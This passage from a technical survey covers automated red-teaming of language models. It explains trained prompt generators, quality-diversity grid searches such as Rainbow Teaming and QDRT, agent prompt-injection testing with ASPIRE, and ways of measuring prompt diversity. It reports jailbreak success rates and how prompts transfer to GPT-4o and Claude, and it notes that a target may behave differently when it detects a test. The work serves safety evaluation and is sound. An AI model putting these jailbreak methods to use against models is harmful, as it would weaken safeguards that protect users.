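where the sum runs over all responses y. Two models that each learnt their own posterior would together give the correct posterior over prompts. Each would also train on graded scores, whereas a single model has to find out how a change to the prompt affects the response and, through it, the verdict. The two-model version's average score of −0.70 was even slightly better than that of the original prompts behind the test criteria, which averaged −0.77.

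The split can fail if the response model writes something that satisfies the judge but that the target would never write. The cross-entropy term in its objective discourages this. The target also doesn't have to reproduce the response exactly, because the judge assesses the target's own output in the final test.

### Strings with known original prompts

Li and colleagues first tested string elicitation on 4,096 test cases where they knew that a suitable prompt existed. They had Llama-3.1 8B continue 64-token passages from FineWeb, a corpus of web pages. They used the base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. The generator saw only the continuation and had to write text that would lead to it. Any text that worked as well as the original passage was acceptable.

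| Generator | Average log-probability of y | Average for the best prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| Round 1 (DPO) | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Round 2 | −1.406 | −1.067 | 2.578 |
| Round 3 | −1.255 | −0.885 | 1.662 |
| Round 4 | −1.015 | −0.599 | 1.088 |
| All four rounds combined | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO made the average prompt better and cut the entropy by more than half. The combined generator's average prompt was worse than DPO's, but its best prompt was better, which matters more to a tester who can try several and keep one. The variety that the researchers had imposed as an extra aim therefore also helped with elicitation.

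The entropy of 1.432 is the average of the four rounds. It leaves out any variety from mixing generators that tend to produce different prompts, so if anything it understates how varied the combined output was.

In one test case, the goal was to elicit an encyclopaedic description of the red panda. The DPO generator wrote a near-copy of the description, relying on the target's tendency to repeat itself. Round 2 produced something like a fact sheet, with common names and measurements, and round 3 produced a report on research into the species' genetics. These prompts lead to the text in different ways, so at least here the rounds produced new strategies as well as new wordings.

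### Requests the target should refuse

The best-known results are from AdvBench, a set of harmful strings and requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The target was the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. For each item, Li and colleagues drew 25 prompts and kept the one that made the target most likely to produce the wanted string. On 50 harmful requests, the success rate rose from 42% after reverse training to 98% after DPO. In their main comparison, the DPO generator's rate is 100%, which is one more request. The generators from the three later rounds each reached between 80% and 88% on their own, and the combined generator reached 98%.

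They report that this significantly outperforms GCG, for which they quote 57% on strings and 56% on requests. But they warn that the numbers are not directly comparable, because the GCG results are for Llama 2 and a different split of the test data. Both differences could account for some of the gap. Their table also includes a search method, Adaptive Attacks, which elicited all of the requests. The generator therefore matched a good search on this benchmark but did not beat it, though its prompts were in ordinary language and at most 128 tokens long.

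There are other reasons to discount the near-perfect scores somewhat. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-4-based grader produces some false positives. The 5,000 DPO examples also came from a language model that had seen items from the test set and written more like them. The generator therefore trained on behaviours very similar to those in the test, which a developer with a truly new concern could not arrange. The web-text experiment avoided this problem because its training strings did not come from the test cases.

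The evidence for variety is weaker for the harmful sentences than for the red panda. Every round succeeded at least 95% of the time, and the combined generator had an entropy of 3.4, compared with 0.1 for DPO. But the published sample prompts are all much alike. They include the sentence and tell the target to output it. The entropy figure is also hard to interpret. A mixture of four equal parts can exceed the average entropy of its parts by at most log 4, or about 1.4, so the combined entropy here would be at most 2.1. The higher figure must come from a different calculation or from different versions of the generators.

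### Using the prompts on other targets

A tester may not have access to the target model's probabilities, so it matters whether prompts found on one model work on others. Li and colleagues sent the DPO generator's prompts for Llama-3.1 8B to three other models, all from 2024. They also repeated the experiment, replacing WildChat in reverse training with UltraChat, a set of conversations written entirely by language models.

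| Target model | Harmful strings | Harmful requests | Harmful requests, UltraChat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B (trained against) | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

The prompts transferred well to a larger model from the same family and much less well to models from other companies. WildChat contains real conversations, and some of those users were probably trying to jailbreak a chatbot. Li and colleagues ran the UltraChat version, shown in the last column, to check whether the generator depended on such examples. The generator did not need them to succeed against its own target, but most or all of its success against GPT-4o and Claude disappeared without them.

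This suggests that the generator learnt both weaknesses particular to Llama-3.1 8B, which it found through DPO, and more general tactics that people had already invented. With 50 requests per cell, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall from 13 successes to none on Claude is unlikely to be due to chance. The result also weakens the claim that training frees the tester from human ideas, since some of those ideas were in the training data.

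The generator can be small. A version with one billion parameters elicited all the harmful strings and 84% of the harmful responses from the 8B target.

### Misconceptions and personality traits

String elicitation covers jailbreaks, for which GCG and similar methods already existed. Written criteria let the same approach elicit far less standard behaviours. Li and colleagues built 3,600 criteria from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. For each question, the target model had to support an incorrect answer.

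The combined generator reached an ASR@25 of 85.2%. For the misconception that the colour red provokes bulls, one DPO prompt asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target replied that the colour and movement of the cape stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. The prompt did not mention the misconception, and someone curious about bullfighting might well ask it. A developer can learn more from a prompt like this than from one that tells the target to repeat a falsehood.

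It is less clear how much of the 85.2% is due to reinforcement learning. Reverse training alone achieved 81.7%, and DPO 83.7%. Li and colleagues compared only these stages of their pipeline, so they give no figure for asking the original TruthfulQA question 25 times. That baseline might do quite well, since people wrote those questions to provoke false answers.

When they pooled the prompts from all three Frank-Wolfe rounds, success rose to 93%, and they concluded that different strategies work for different behaviours. But the pool contained 75 prompts per behaviour, and 75 prompts from a single round would also have beaten 25. If the rounds had failed on unrelated sets of behaviours, pooling would have raised success to about 99.6%, so they evidently failed on many of the same behaviours. Some strategies may still work where others fail.

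Another test used 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behaviour from the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders. The success rate was 75.5% after reverse training and 80.7% for the combined generator, with no visible gain from the later rounds. Many of these successes may be weak evidence of the target's own tendencies. Several sample prompts are requests to rewrite a passage by someone who cannot part with their possessions. The judge accepts the response because it describes a person who hoards, even though the target only edited the passage.

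One of the misconception examples has a similar problem. The prompt is a first-person account of turning into a vampire, and the target continues the account. The judge counts this as support for the belief that vampire bites turn people into vampires, although many readers would call it fiction. In both experiments, Llama-3.1 8B was both the target and the judge that supplied the training scores, so it might have made the same mistakes in both roles.

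### When training stops short of the posterior

The Bayesian argument describes the best possible generator. An actual generator might fall short of it because the optimum is itself narrow, or because training cannot reach it.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the optimum gives every option some probability if the reference model also does. The paper concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. This guarantee is weak in practice. In the example with three prompts, the start of the sentence keeps a probability of 0.8% at β = 0.1, so a tester who draws 25 prompts will usually not see it.

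GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, locate the problem in the objective itself. The ratio between two prompts at the optimum is

p\*(x₁) / p\*(x₂) = [p(x₁) / p(x₂)] · [p(y|x₁) / p(y|x₂)]^(1/β).

With a small β, a modest difference in effectiveness becomes an enormous difference in frequency. If two prompts are equally effective, the second factor is 1 and β does not affect their ratio, so an unusual strategy stays as rare, relative to a common one, as it was before training. Even perfect optimisation of the objective would therefore produce narrow output. The proposed remedy is to raise the reward for successful outputs that the reference model finds improbable, until all good outputs are equally likely. A tester who wants a catalogue of strategies might prefer that, but one who wants to know what probably caused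 a response should keep the prior ratios, because they reflect how common each prompt is.

The other difficulty is that a real network may be unable to represent the posterior, as Korbak and colleagues point out. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, gives an exact result for the extreme case in which a distribution has several separate parts and the model can represent any one of them but no combination. Minimising KL(q ‖ p\*) then selects the part with the largest weight, and the remaining divergence is −log of that weight. If the generator in the example could write only one prompt, it would write the start of the sentence, with a divergence of −log 0.62, or 0.47, rather than the request for repetition, with a divergence of 0.98. The objective has no separate penalty for leaving out the request, which accounts for 37% of the posterior.

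In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dymetman studies a case small enough to compute exactly. The outputs are the 27 possible sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and the nine whose first and last tokens match are valid. The model conditions each token only on the one before it, so the last token cannot depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on just one sequence. The same model could have come much closer to the ideal distribution, but a narrow distribution that was nearly always valid did better on the objective.

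Dymetman's toy model has far less capacity than a large language model, and its reward is either 1 or 0, whereas string elicitation uses graded probabilities. His result shows a tendency but does not predict how far a particular generator will narrow. It is most relevant to training on a judge's yes-or-no verdicts.

Frank-Wolfe rounds are a sensible response to both problems, because several narrow generators can together cover strategies that one would miss. If one generator only asks for repetition and another only writes the start of the sentence, an equal mixture of them has a KL divergence of 0.03 from the posterior, compared with 0.47 for the better one alone. The method depends on later rounds finding new strategies that work, not just new wordings. They did this more convincingly for the red panda than for the harmful sentences.

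### Whose prompts the prior describes

Even a perfect posterior depends on the quality of its prior. The objective uses the target model's estimate of how probable a text is as the prior. This favours readable prompts over incoherent strings of tokens, but it does not measure how often people send them. For example, a sentence from an encyclopaedia is very plausible text, but people are unlikely to send it to a chatbot. The mix of real messages also varies between products, so a coding assistant and a companion app built on the same model would need different priors.

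The weights can weaken the prior further. For the web-text experiment, Li and colleagues set β₁ to 0.6 and β₂ to 0.1, which raises p(x) to the power of one sixth. The prior then lowers the probability of a prompt a million times less plausible than another by only a factor of ten in the ideal distribution, and a small advantage in effectiveness can make up for that. Some of the published prompts for harmful sentences, especially from the later rounds, trail off into garbled repetition despite the fluency term.

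*BLOOM-WILT*, a system that searches for rare behaviours in multi-turn conversations, is also motivated by the concern that many optimised attacks are inputs no user would type. Its own scenarios come from a language model, and the paper acknowledges that they are sometimes contrived. A capable target might notice that it is being tested and behave differently than it would with real users. The paper proposes starting from real user messages as an improvement. The equivalent change to the generator's objective would be to replace p(x) with a model trained on such messages, which would leave the derivation of the posterior unchanged.

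Transluce, the non-profit lab where several of Li's co-authors work, has continued this line of work. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the lab trains generators with reinforcement learning to write realistic prompts for newer open models and has proposed a lower bound on how often a specified behaviour occurs.

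## The case for searching over a fixed grid of attack types

A training objective can reward variety without specifying which differences matter. In Li and colleagues' experiments, extra rounds of training led to new ways of eliciting the red panda description, but mostly to new wordings for the harmful sentences. Supporters of a third approach prefer to list the kinds of prompt they care about and look for a success in each. Such a list makes gaps visible. A tester may not notice that a generator never writes role-play prompts, but if the list has an entry for role play, the tester can see that it is empty or that nothing in it works.

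The list also stops a search from using its whole budget on the first trick that succeeds. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) applies the worst-case argument to techniques, arguing that an evaluation that omits the technique a target handles worst makes the target look safer than it is. It cites tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique.

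### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

Quality-diversity search comes from evolutionary computation. It looks for a set of solutions that all work well and that differ in ways the user has specified. Let f(x) measure how well a prompt x works and let d(x) describe its kind. For every kind z on the list, the search looks for

argmax of f(x) over all x with d(x) = z.

This is like running one per-prompt search for each kind, except that each search can build on solutions found by the others. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, stores the best solution of each kind in a grid called an archive. It repeatedly takes a stored solution, changes it at random, determines which cell the new version belongs in, and keeps it if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

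*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy et al., 2024) adapted this algorithm to red-teaming. Its main grid has ten risk categories on one axis and ten attack styles, such as slang and role play, on the other. One language model, the mutator, rewrites prompts, and another acts as the judge.

As a harmless example, suppose the tester wants the target to urge daily exercise, and lists three subjects and three styles. Each cell holds one prompt, and the numbers below are a scoring model's estimates of the probability that the response urges exercise.

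| | Plain question | Role play | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cooking | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Travel | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

To start an update, the program picks a parent prompt uniformly at random. Say it picks the travel role play, in which a tour guide plans a visitor's day. The program then picks a destination cell, favouring those with low scores. If it weights each cell by e^(−5 × score), it picks the sleep and slang cell 38% of the time and the highest-scoring cell, travel and role play, about 1% of the time.

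Suppose the destination cell is sleep and slang. The mutator rewrites the parent once for each axis. It first changes the subject, so the guide now works at a sleep clinic, and then the style, so the prompt becomes a slangy question about how to sleep better. If the result still shares too much wording with the parent, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, for example by recommending a run every morning. The judge compares this answer with the response to the cell's current prompt, which only suggested a darker room. It prefers the new answer, so the new prompt replaces the old one. The other eight cells, including the parent's, don't change.

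Samvelyan and colleagues change ordinary MAP-Elites in two ways. First, they choose the cell before the mutator writes the prompt, because a classifier that sorted prompts afterwards could make mistakes, and because without a target cell the mutator might miss whole categories. Second, they have the judge compare two responses instead of scoring each one. Language models' judgments match people's more often on comparisons than on scores, and once a prompt has the maximum score, scoring can't show that a new one is better.

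After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the archive produced unsafe responses from Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only the prompts that survived in each cell, so they don't show how many attempts failed during the search.

In Samvelyan and colleagues' safety experiments, the full method, which shares prompts between cells, did better than a version that only reworked each prompt within its own cell. They also searched for trivia questions that a small model would answer wrongly, on a grid of topic, question word and length. The mutator filled 97% of the cells, with a mean score of 0.91, when it reworked stored questions, and 90%, with a mean of 0.79, when it wrote every question from scratch.

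Another test compared the grid search with PAIR on 100 specific harmful behaviours, using the same model to write prompts for both. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, recorded at least one success for 41 behaviours with 1,000 grid prompts and for 11 behaviours with 2,000 PAIR prompts. The benchmark's own classifier recorded successes for only seven behaviours and one behaviour, respectively. The grid search did better according to both classifiers, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

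### Generators trained to fill the grid

An archive with one prompt per cell is small, and a tester who wants more prompts has to enlarge the grid or run the search again. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (QDRT), Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) instead train generators that take a cell as input. They call this behaviour-conditioned training, although their "behaviour" includes the style of the prompt as well as what the target does. Their grid has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles.

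For risk category c, style s and prompt x, the reward is

r(c, s, x) = E[p(c|x, y) · p(s|x) · r(x, y)],

where the average runs over the target's responses y. The factors are the probability that the response falls in the requested category, the probability that the prompt has the requested style, and the probability that the response is unsafe. Because they multiply, a generator gains little by falling back on a favourite style. A prompt that almost always works (0.95) in the right category (0.9) but probably the wrong style (0.1) receives 0.09. One that works less often (0.6) but fits the category and the style (0.9 each) receives 0.49.

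Training also reuses earlier prompts from a replay buffer. An ordinary buffer keeps the highest-scoring prompts overall, so prompts in an easy style can crowd out the rest. Wang and colleagues keep a separate buffer for each cell, and a new prompt can replace only the weakest prompt in its own cell. They train four generators, all based on GPT-2 (a small model from 2019), and divide the styles among them. Every 400 training steps, they reassign the styles by giving each generator in turn the unassigned style that it writes most often.

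They compared QDRT with Rainbow Teaming, with a variant called Ruby Teaming that also remembers past successes, and with REINFORCE and GFlowNets, two ways of training a generator that receives no cell as input. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, while GFlowNets trains the generator to write each prompt with probability proportional to its reward. The table also includes a generator trained only to imitate examples labelled with their cells. The table gives the share of cells filled and, in brackets, the QD-score, which is the sum of the harm scores of the best prompt in each cell, up to a maximum of 154.

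| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% (32.1) | 66% (53.2) | 46% (60.0) |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% (45.5) | 82% (74.8) | 54% (64.6) |
| REINFORCE | 58% (64.2) | 58% (63.9) | 68% (81.2) |
| GFlowNets | 74% (80.2) | 75% (77.0) | 80% (101.3) |
| Imitation, given the cell | 75% (64.0) | 83% (66.3) | 82% (101.1) |
| QDRT | 96% (102.2) | 98% (93.9) | 98% (130.2) |

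A cell counts as filled if it contains any prompt, even one that rarely works. On Llama, QDRT filled more cells than GFlowNets, but its prompts were no better on average: the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells was 0.69 for QDRT and 0.70 for GFlowNets. This is still a gain if, as seems likely, the additional cells were the harder ones.

A generator trained only by imitation and given a grid cell as input filled at least as many cells as GFlowNets. Much of the breadth therefore comes from telling the generator what kind of prompt to write. Adding reinforcement learning and the other parts of QDRT raised the filled share of the grid by 15 to 21 percentage points.

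The comparison favours QDRT in two ways. Its reward is based on the same grid that the researchers use for scoring, while the rewards for REINFORCE and GFlowNets do not depend on it. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming also started from raw benchmark prompts, which filled 11% to 13% of the cells, while the trained generators started from prompts that PAIR had improved, which filled 32% to 37%. The table is therefore good evidence that conditioning on the cell broadens a generator's output, but weak evidence that training beats search on the same grid.

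### Prompts in the wrong cell

Rainbow Teaming gives the mutator a cell's label as an instruction but doesn't check that the resulting prompt follows it. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the filter for similar wording, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the overlap in wording between the archive's prompts (self-BLEU, on a scale from 0 to 1) rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had found prompts that worked in almost any cell and reused them. The archive would have looked as complete as before, with a success in nearly every cell. The filter reduces this problem but compares each prompt only with its parent, so near-copies of other prompts in the archive can still get in.

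Scores can depend on which classifier sorts the prompts. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to identify the style of each prompt, then had a model from another company, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, label the same prompts again. With the new labels, QDRT's score fell by 6% on Llama, 2% on Gemma and 10% on Qwen. It stayed well ahead of REINFORCE and GFlowNets, whose scores also fell, so the ranking does not depend on one classifier. But both classifiers chose from the same list of 11 styles, and Wang and colleagues leave testing a different list to future work.

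Two judges can also agree on a label that is of little use to the developer. Slang and misspelling are separate styles on the list, but both might work on a target because its safety training contained only standard English. Prompts in the two cells would then exploit the same weakness. Conversely, prompts with the same label can work on the target in different ways.

Readable labels at least make such errors easier to spot. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) describes a search whose cells combine a strategy with an encoding. Defenders can then group the results and decide what to fix first, though the search space is smaller.

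### What the list leaves out

Suppose a tester wants a model to output "over the lazy dog" and lists three prompt styles: polite, curt and misspelt. These styles differ only in wording, so the search could reach full coverage by filling every cell with a request to repeat the phrase, without ever trying "The quick brown fox jumps" as a prompt. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are fixed in advance and suggest that future methods could discover them automatically.

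Overly broad entries in a list can also hide strategies. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attack types and the benchmarks that test for them, identifies sixty entries in its own taxonomy that each contain at least ten distinct techniques. One of these, for attacks in which a language model repeatedly refines a prompt, contains 57. The audit also found seven kinds of attack that tamper with a model's internals to disrupt a service, and none of the benchmarks covered any of them.

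Broad categories are especially harmful in an archive that keeps one prompt per cell, because when two strategies fall in the same cell, the search deletes the weaker one. In the example, both the request for repetition and the start of the sentence could count as plain prompts, and the archive would keep only one. Finer categories would separate them, but the number of cells grows quickly. Adding a third axis with ten values to a ten-by-ten grid increases the number of cells from 100 to 1,000.

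One reply is to let the list grow, and *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that adds new attacks to a toolbox over time and writes the code for them itself. Its language model proposed attacks such as role play, emotional manipulation, technical jargon and uncommon dialects. Rainbow Teaming already included all four, so a list that a model extends may still repeat what people have thought of.

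Another reply is to group prompts by similarity during the search instead of using a list. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) tested this with two measures of similarity and two ways of forming groups, which the paper calls species. They ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run. Groups based on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as numbers, mostly stayed on one topic.

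The other measure used a model that estimates whether one text implies another. Combined with a method that links nearby prompts into chains, it produced a few large groups with mixed topics. The first and third prompts in a chain may have little in common, even though both resemble the second.

The best prompts became less diverse in meaning under all four combinations, and more species did not reliably make them more varied. Removing the list therefore shifts the problem to choosing a similarity measure. As Shelar and Desell note, two differently worded prompts may still have the same effect on the target.

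### A map that grows during the search

*ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) gets better results from a list specific to the target. Google's system tests AI agents for prompt injection. It defines a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, a method of manipulation and an environment, which is where the agent encounters the hidden instruction. In a harmless example, an official-sounding note (the method) in a calendar entry (the environment) might make the agent create a reminder the user didn't ask for (the consequence).

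ASPIRE reads the descriptions of the agent's tools and draws a graph of the paths by which outside text might lead to an action. After each test, it marks paths on the graph as supported, blocked or untested. One language-model component, the Explore expert, proposes tests in uncertain areas. Another, the Exploit expert, repairs attempts that nearly worked and checks whether known successes carry over to other settings. The experts decide only what to test, and a separate component writes the prompts.

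The researchers ran the system with each expert alone and with both together. Success rates are shares of the tests the system carried out.

| Version | Attack success rate | Unique vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Exploiting had a higher success rate than exploring but found less than a third as many vulnerabilities, so a tester who looked only at success rates would prefer the version that found fewer. If both versions ran the same number of tests, exploiting had nearly four times as many successes per vulnerability, which means most of its successes repeated vulnerabilities it had already found.

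However, the exploit-only version could work only on candidates from the initial reading of the tools, so its design explains part of its narrowness. The full system may also have run more tests than either version alone, since each expert can propose up to eight per round. Extra tests could explain some of the increase from 81 to 96, but not the higher success rate.

Without the graph, the success rate fell to zero. This supports organising a search around an explicit map, and it weakens the objection that such a map cannot change after it is drawn up. ASPIRE has an easier task in one respect, because the system can read a list of an agent's tools and data sources, while nobody has a comparable list of the ways to phrase a request to a chatbot.

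### Searching for the categories themselves

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search over categories of user messages. Each category is a short description, such as messages in Chinese that ask about family roles. The search looks for categories in which the target often breaks a given principle, such as not claiming to have a human past. Rahn and colleagues share the concern behind *BLOOM-WILT* about optimised prompts that no user would type. The exact wording matters less if a whole category causes failures. They add that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures.

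The training data came from 1.4 million public messages to chatbots. Claude 3.7 Sonnet described ten attributes of each message, covering tone, style, content and format. One model was trained on these descriptions to propose categories, and another to write messages that fit a category. To score a category, the second model writes 16 messages, which are sent to the target. A third model, trained to measure violations of the principle, rates each response, and the category's score is the average of these ratings.

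Category-Level RL, one of the two search methods, uses reinforcement learning to train the model that proposes categories. The model that writes messages stays fixed, which keeps the messages natural and varied. During training, the reward for a category is the highest of its 16 scores instead of the average, because this led to categories with higher averages.

The other method, Query-Category Iteration, requires no training. It keeps the five highest-scoring messages so far and asks Claude which attributes they share. It then drops some of those attributes, tries new messages that fit the rest, and updates the five. Dropping attributes helps separate the ones that cause the violation from incidental ones.

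Random sampling can try 6,400 categories with 102,400 messages to the target. Category-Level RL and Query-Category Iteration both found worse violations than random sampling in all twelve published combinations of four target models and three principles. Category-Level RL scored higher than Query-Category Iteration in seven combinations and lower in five, but Query-Category Iteration made faster progress when the number of messages was small.

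Some categories would be hard to list in advance. For example, when users asked Claude Sonnet 4 for an essay about the Spring Festival, it wrote as if remembering a childhood in China. Attributes of a prompt can also interact. Rahn and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. A grid of topics by attack styles would miss this unless someone had thought to add language and format as axes.

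Query-Category Iteration still depends on what Claude identified in the original messages, and it doesn't check every attack type as a fixed grid does. Each run reports only the highest-scoring category, so it can miss milder problems. The search also settles quickly near its starting point, so the researchers run 15 searches in parallel.

Another objection to grids is that their cells differ in importance. The QD-score gives defamation in slang the same weight as violent crime by role play, and Rainbow Teaming directs extra effort to the cells with the lowest scores, whether or not anyone would ever send such prompts. Categories of ordinary messages can address this objection, because a developer can multiply each category's share of traffic by its rate of violations. If one message in 100,000 belongs to a category and 30% of the responses break the principle, a service with 100 million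 messages a day should expect about 300 violations a day. The developer would need its own logs to estimate the share, and the calculation applies only to ordinary users, not to determined attackers.

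## What measures of diversity and coverage count

Li and colleagues measured the variety of their prompts by entropy, Samvelyan and colleagues by overlap in wording, and Wang and colleagues by the number of filled cells. These scores can't be converted into one another, and the same set of prompts can do well on one measure and badly on another. Whether one approach finds more varied prompts than another therefore depends on the measure used.

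### Words, meanings and probabilities

Self-BLEU measures shared wording. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, scores a text by how many of its short word sequences (usually one to four words long) also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the rest of the set as the references:

self-BLEU = (1/N) Σᵢ BLEU(xᵢ, the other N − 1 prompts).

Self-BLEU measures how much the prompts in a set share word sequences, using only their text. A value of 1 means that the prompts are copies of one another, and a value near 0 means that they share almost no sequences. Some papers report 1 − self-BLEU, so that higher is better. Swapping words for synonyms is enough to improve the score. A related measure, distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in the set by the total number.

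Mean pairwise embedding distance tries to measure meaning. A sentence encoder turns each prompt xᵢ into an embedding vector eᵢ, and the measure is

the average of 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) over all pairs of prompts.

It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way. A new subject usually moves it more than a new wording does.

The Vendi score uses the same vectors but gives an effective number of distinct prompts. Put the cosine similarities in an N × N matrix, divide it by N, and find its eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_N, which add up to 1. Then

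Vendi = exp(−Σᵣ λᵣ log λᵣ).

The Vendi score is 1 for identical vectors and N for N vectors all at right angles. It can distinguish sets that have the same mean distance. Eight prompts in two clusters of four, identical within a cluster and unrelated between clusters, have a mean distance of 0.57 and a Vendi score of 2. If all eight were instead 0.57 apart from one another, the score would be 5.3.

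Entropy under the generator, the average of −log q(x|y) over its prompts, requires the generator's own probabilities. A tester therefore can't calculate it for prompts from a person, or for most searches. It also mixes wording with strategy. If each prompt uses exactly one strategy, then

entropy of prompts = entropy of strategies + average entropy of the wording within a strategy.

A generator with 1,000 equally likely wordings of one strategy has an entropy of 6.9, compared with 1.4 for a generator with four equally likely strategies and one wording for each. An entropy bonus in training can therefore reward a generator that only adds new wordings. This may be why Li and colleagues' generators had high entropy on the harmful sentences even though the sample prompts were much alike.

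### Strategies and lists

Other measures start with a classifier, usually a language model, that assigns each prompt a strategy from a list. If p_s is the share of prompts with strategy s, the entropy over strategy labels is

H = −Σ_s p_s log p_s,

and exp(H) is the effective number of strategies, meaning the number of equally common strategies that would have the same entropy. Rewording a prompt has no effect unless the label changes. For *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o picked the main strategy of about 250 prompts from each of two generators, using a published list of 35. The entropies were 2.20 and 0.90 bits, or 4.6 and 1.9 effective strategies. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, instead divides the entropy by its maximum, so that scores run from 0 to 1.

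The Vendi score equals the effective number of strategies if two prompts have similarity 1 when they share a label and 0 when they don't. The main difference is that the Vendi score uses an encoder to decide which prompts are alike, while the effective number uses a classifier.

In its simplest form, coverage is the share of entries on a stated list that have at least one success, but researchers set different bars. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories a run activates. Hu and colleagues use 112 combinations of policy and language, and count one as covered only if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts succeed and differ enough in wording. Under a one-success rule, a single chance success can make a category count as covered, while Hu and colleagues' rule misses uncommon weaknesses.

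### Eight successful prompts

The table below compares three generators that have each written eight successful prompts for the same behaviour. The last two columns use similarities from *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which embedded prompts for 50 harmful behaviours. With one encoder and one list of strategies, two prompts for the same behaviour had an average cosine similarity of 0.717 if they shared a strategy and 0.649 if they didn't. The calculation assumes that every pair has the average similarity for its type.

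| Prompts per strategy | Strategies covered | Effective number of strategies | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.8 |
| 5, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.9 | 0.33 | 3.2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 0.34 | 3.3 |

The last two generators have the same coverage but different effective numbers, because one of them uses a single strategy for five of its eight prompts. The embedding measures rank the three generators correctly but give them very similar scores. Quadrupling the number of strategies raises the Vendi score by only about 15%. These measures also score a generator with one strategy as if it had almost three distinct prompts, because different wordings of the same strategy have different vectors.

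Word overlap can fail completely as a measure of the first generator's diversity. Suppose the behaviour is again urging daily exercise, and the generator's prompts include "How can I sleep better?", "What helps a person rest at night?" and "Any tips for beating insomnia?" Eight questions like these, with no words in common, would have a self-BLEU of 0, the best possible score. Yet they all use the same strategy of asking a health question that people commonly answer by recommending exercise. Conversely, eight prompts that share a long introduction would have a high self-BLEU even if their last sentences used four different strategies.

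### Comparisons with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested whether automatic measures can tell new content from new wording. Crowd workers wrote five responses to a text, varying the content as much as possible, then chose one response and reworded it five times. The researchers used rank correlation to calculate how well each measure separated the varied sets from the reworded ones. Across three writing tasks, the correlation was 0.33 to 0.57 for distinct word sequences, 0.59 to 0.77 for the best embedding measure, and 0.63 to 0.85 for other people's ratings.

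In another test, Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. A measure of distinct word sequences followed the temperature more closely than people's ratings of diversity did, and they concluded that temperature mostly changes form. A tester who raises a generator's temperature may therefore get a much better self-BLEU but few new strategies.

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared twelve measures and reached a similar conclusion. In one of their examples, four sentences about a couple and a dog in a park are near-paraphrases, while another four describe somewhat different situations. The paraphrases score as more diverse on word overlap (0.593 against 0.486) but less diverse on a version of the Vendi score (1.9 against 2.7). The reference ratings in the main comparison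 came from GPT-4o, which agreed with human annotators on 80.6% of the pairs checked.

Zhang and colleagues also found that word-overlap measures give high scores to nonsense, such as sentences with their words in random order. *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs* (2024) similarly points out that a model that writes random words gets a perfect self-BLEU. GCG's unreadable suffixes would probably score very well too, so a good self-BLEU means little unless the prompts are also readable.

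These comparisons favour embeddings over word overlap, but they were based on the content of ordinary sentences. Even prompts on different subjects can use the same strategy. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on eliciting prompts, with people judging whether two prompts work on the target in the same way.

### Which prompts go into the set

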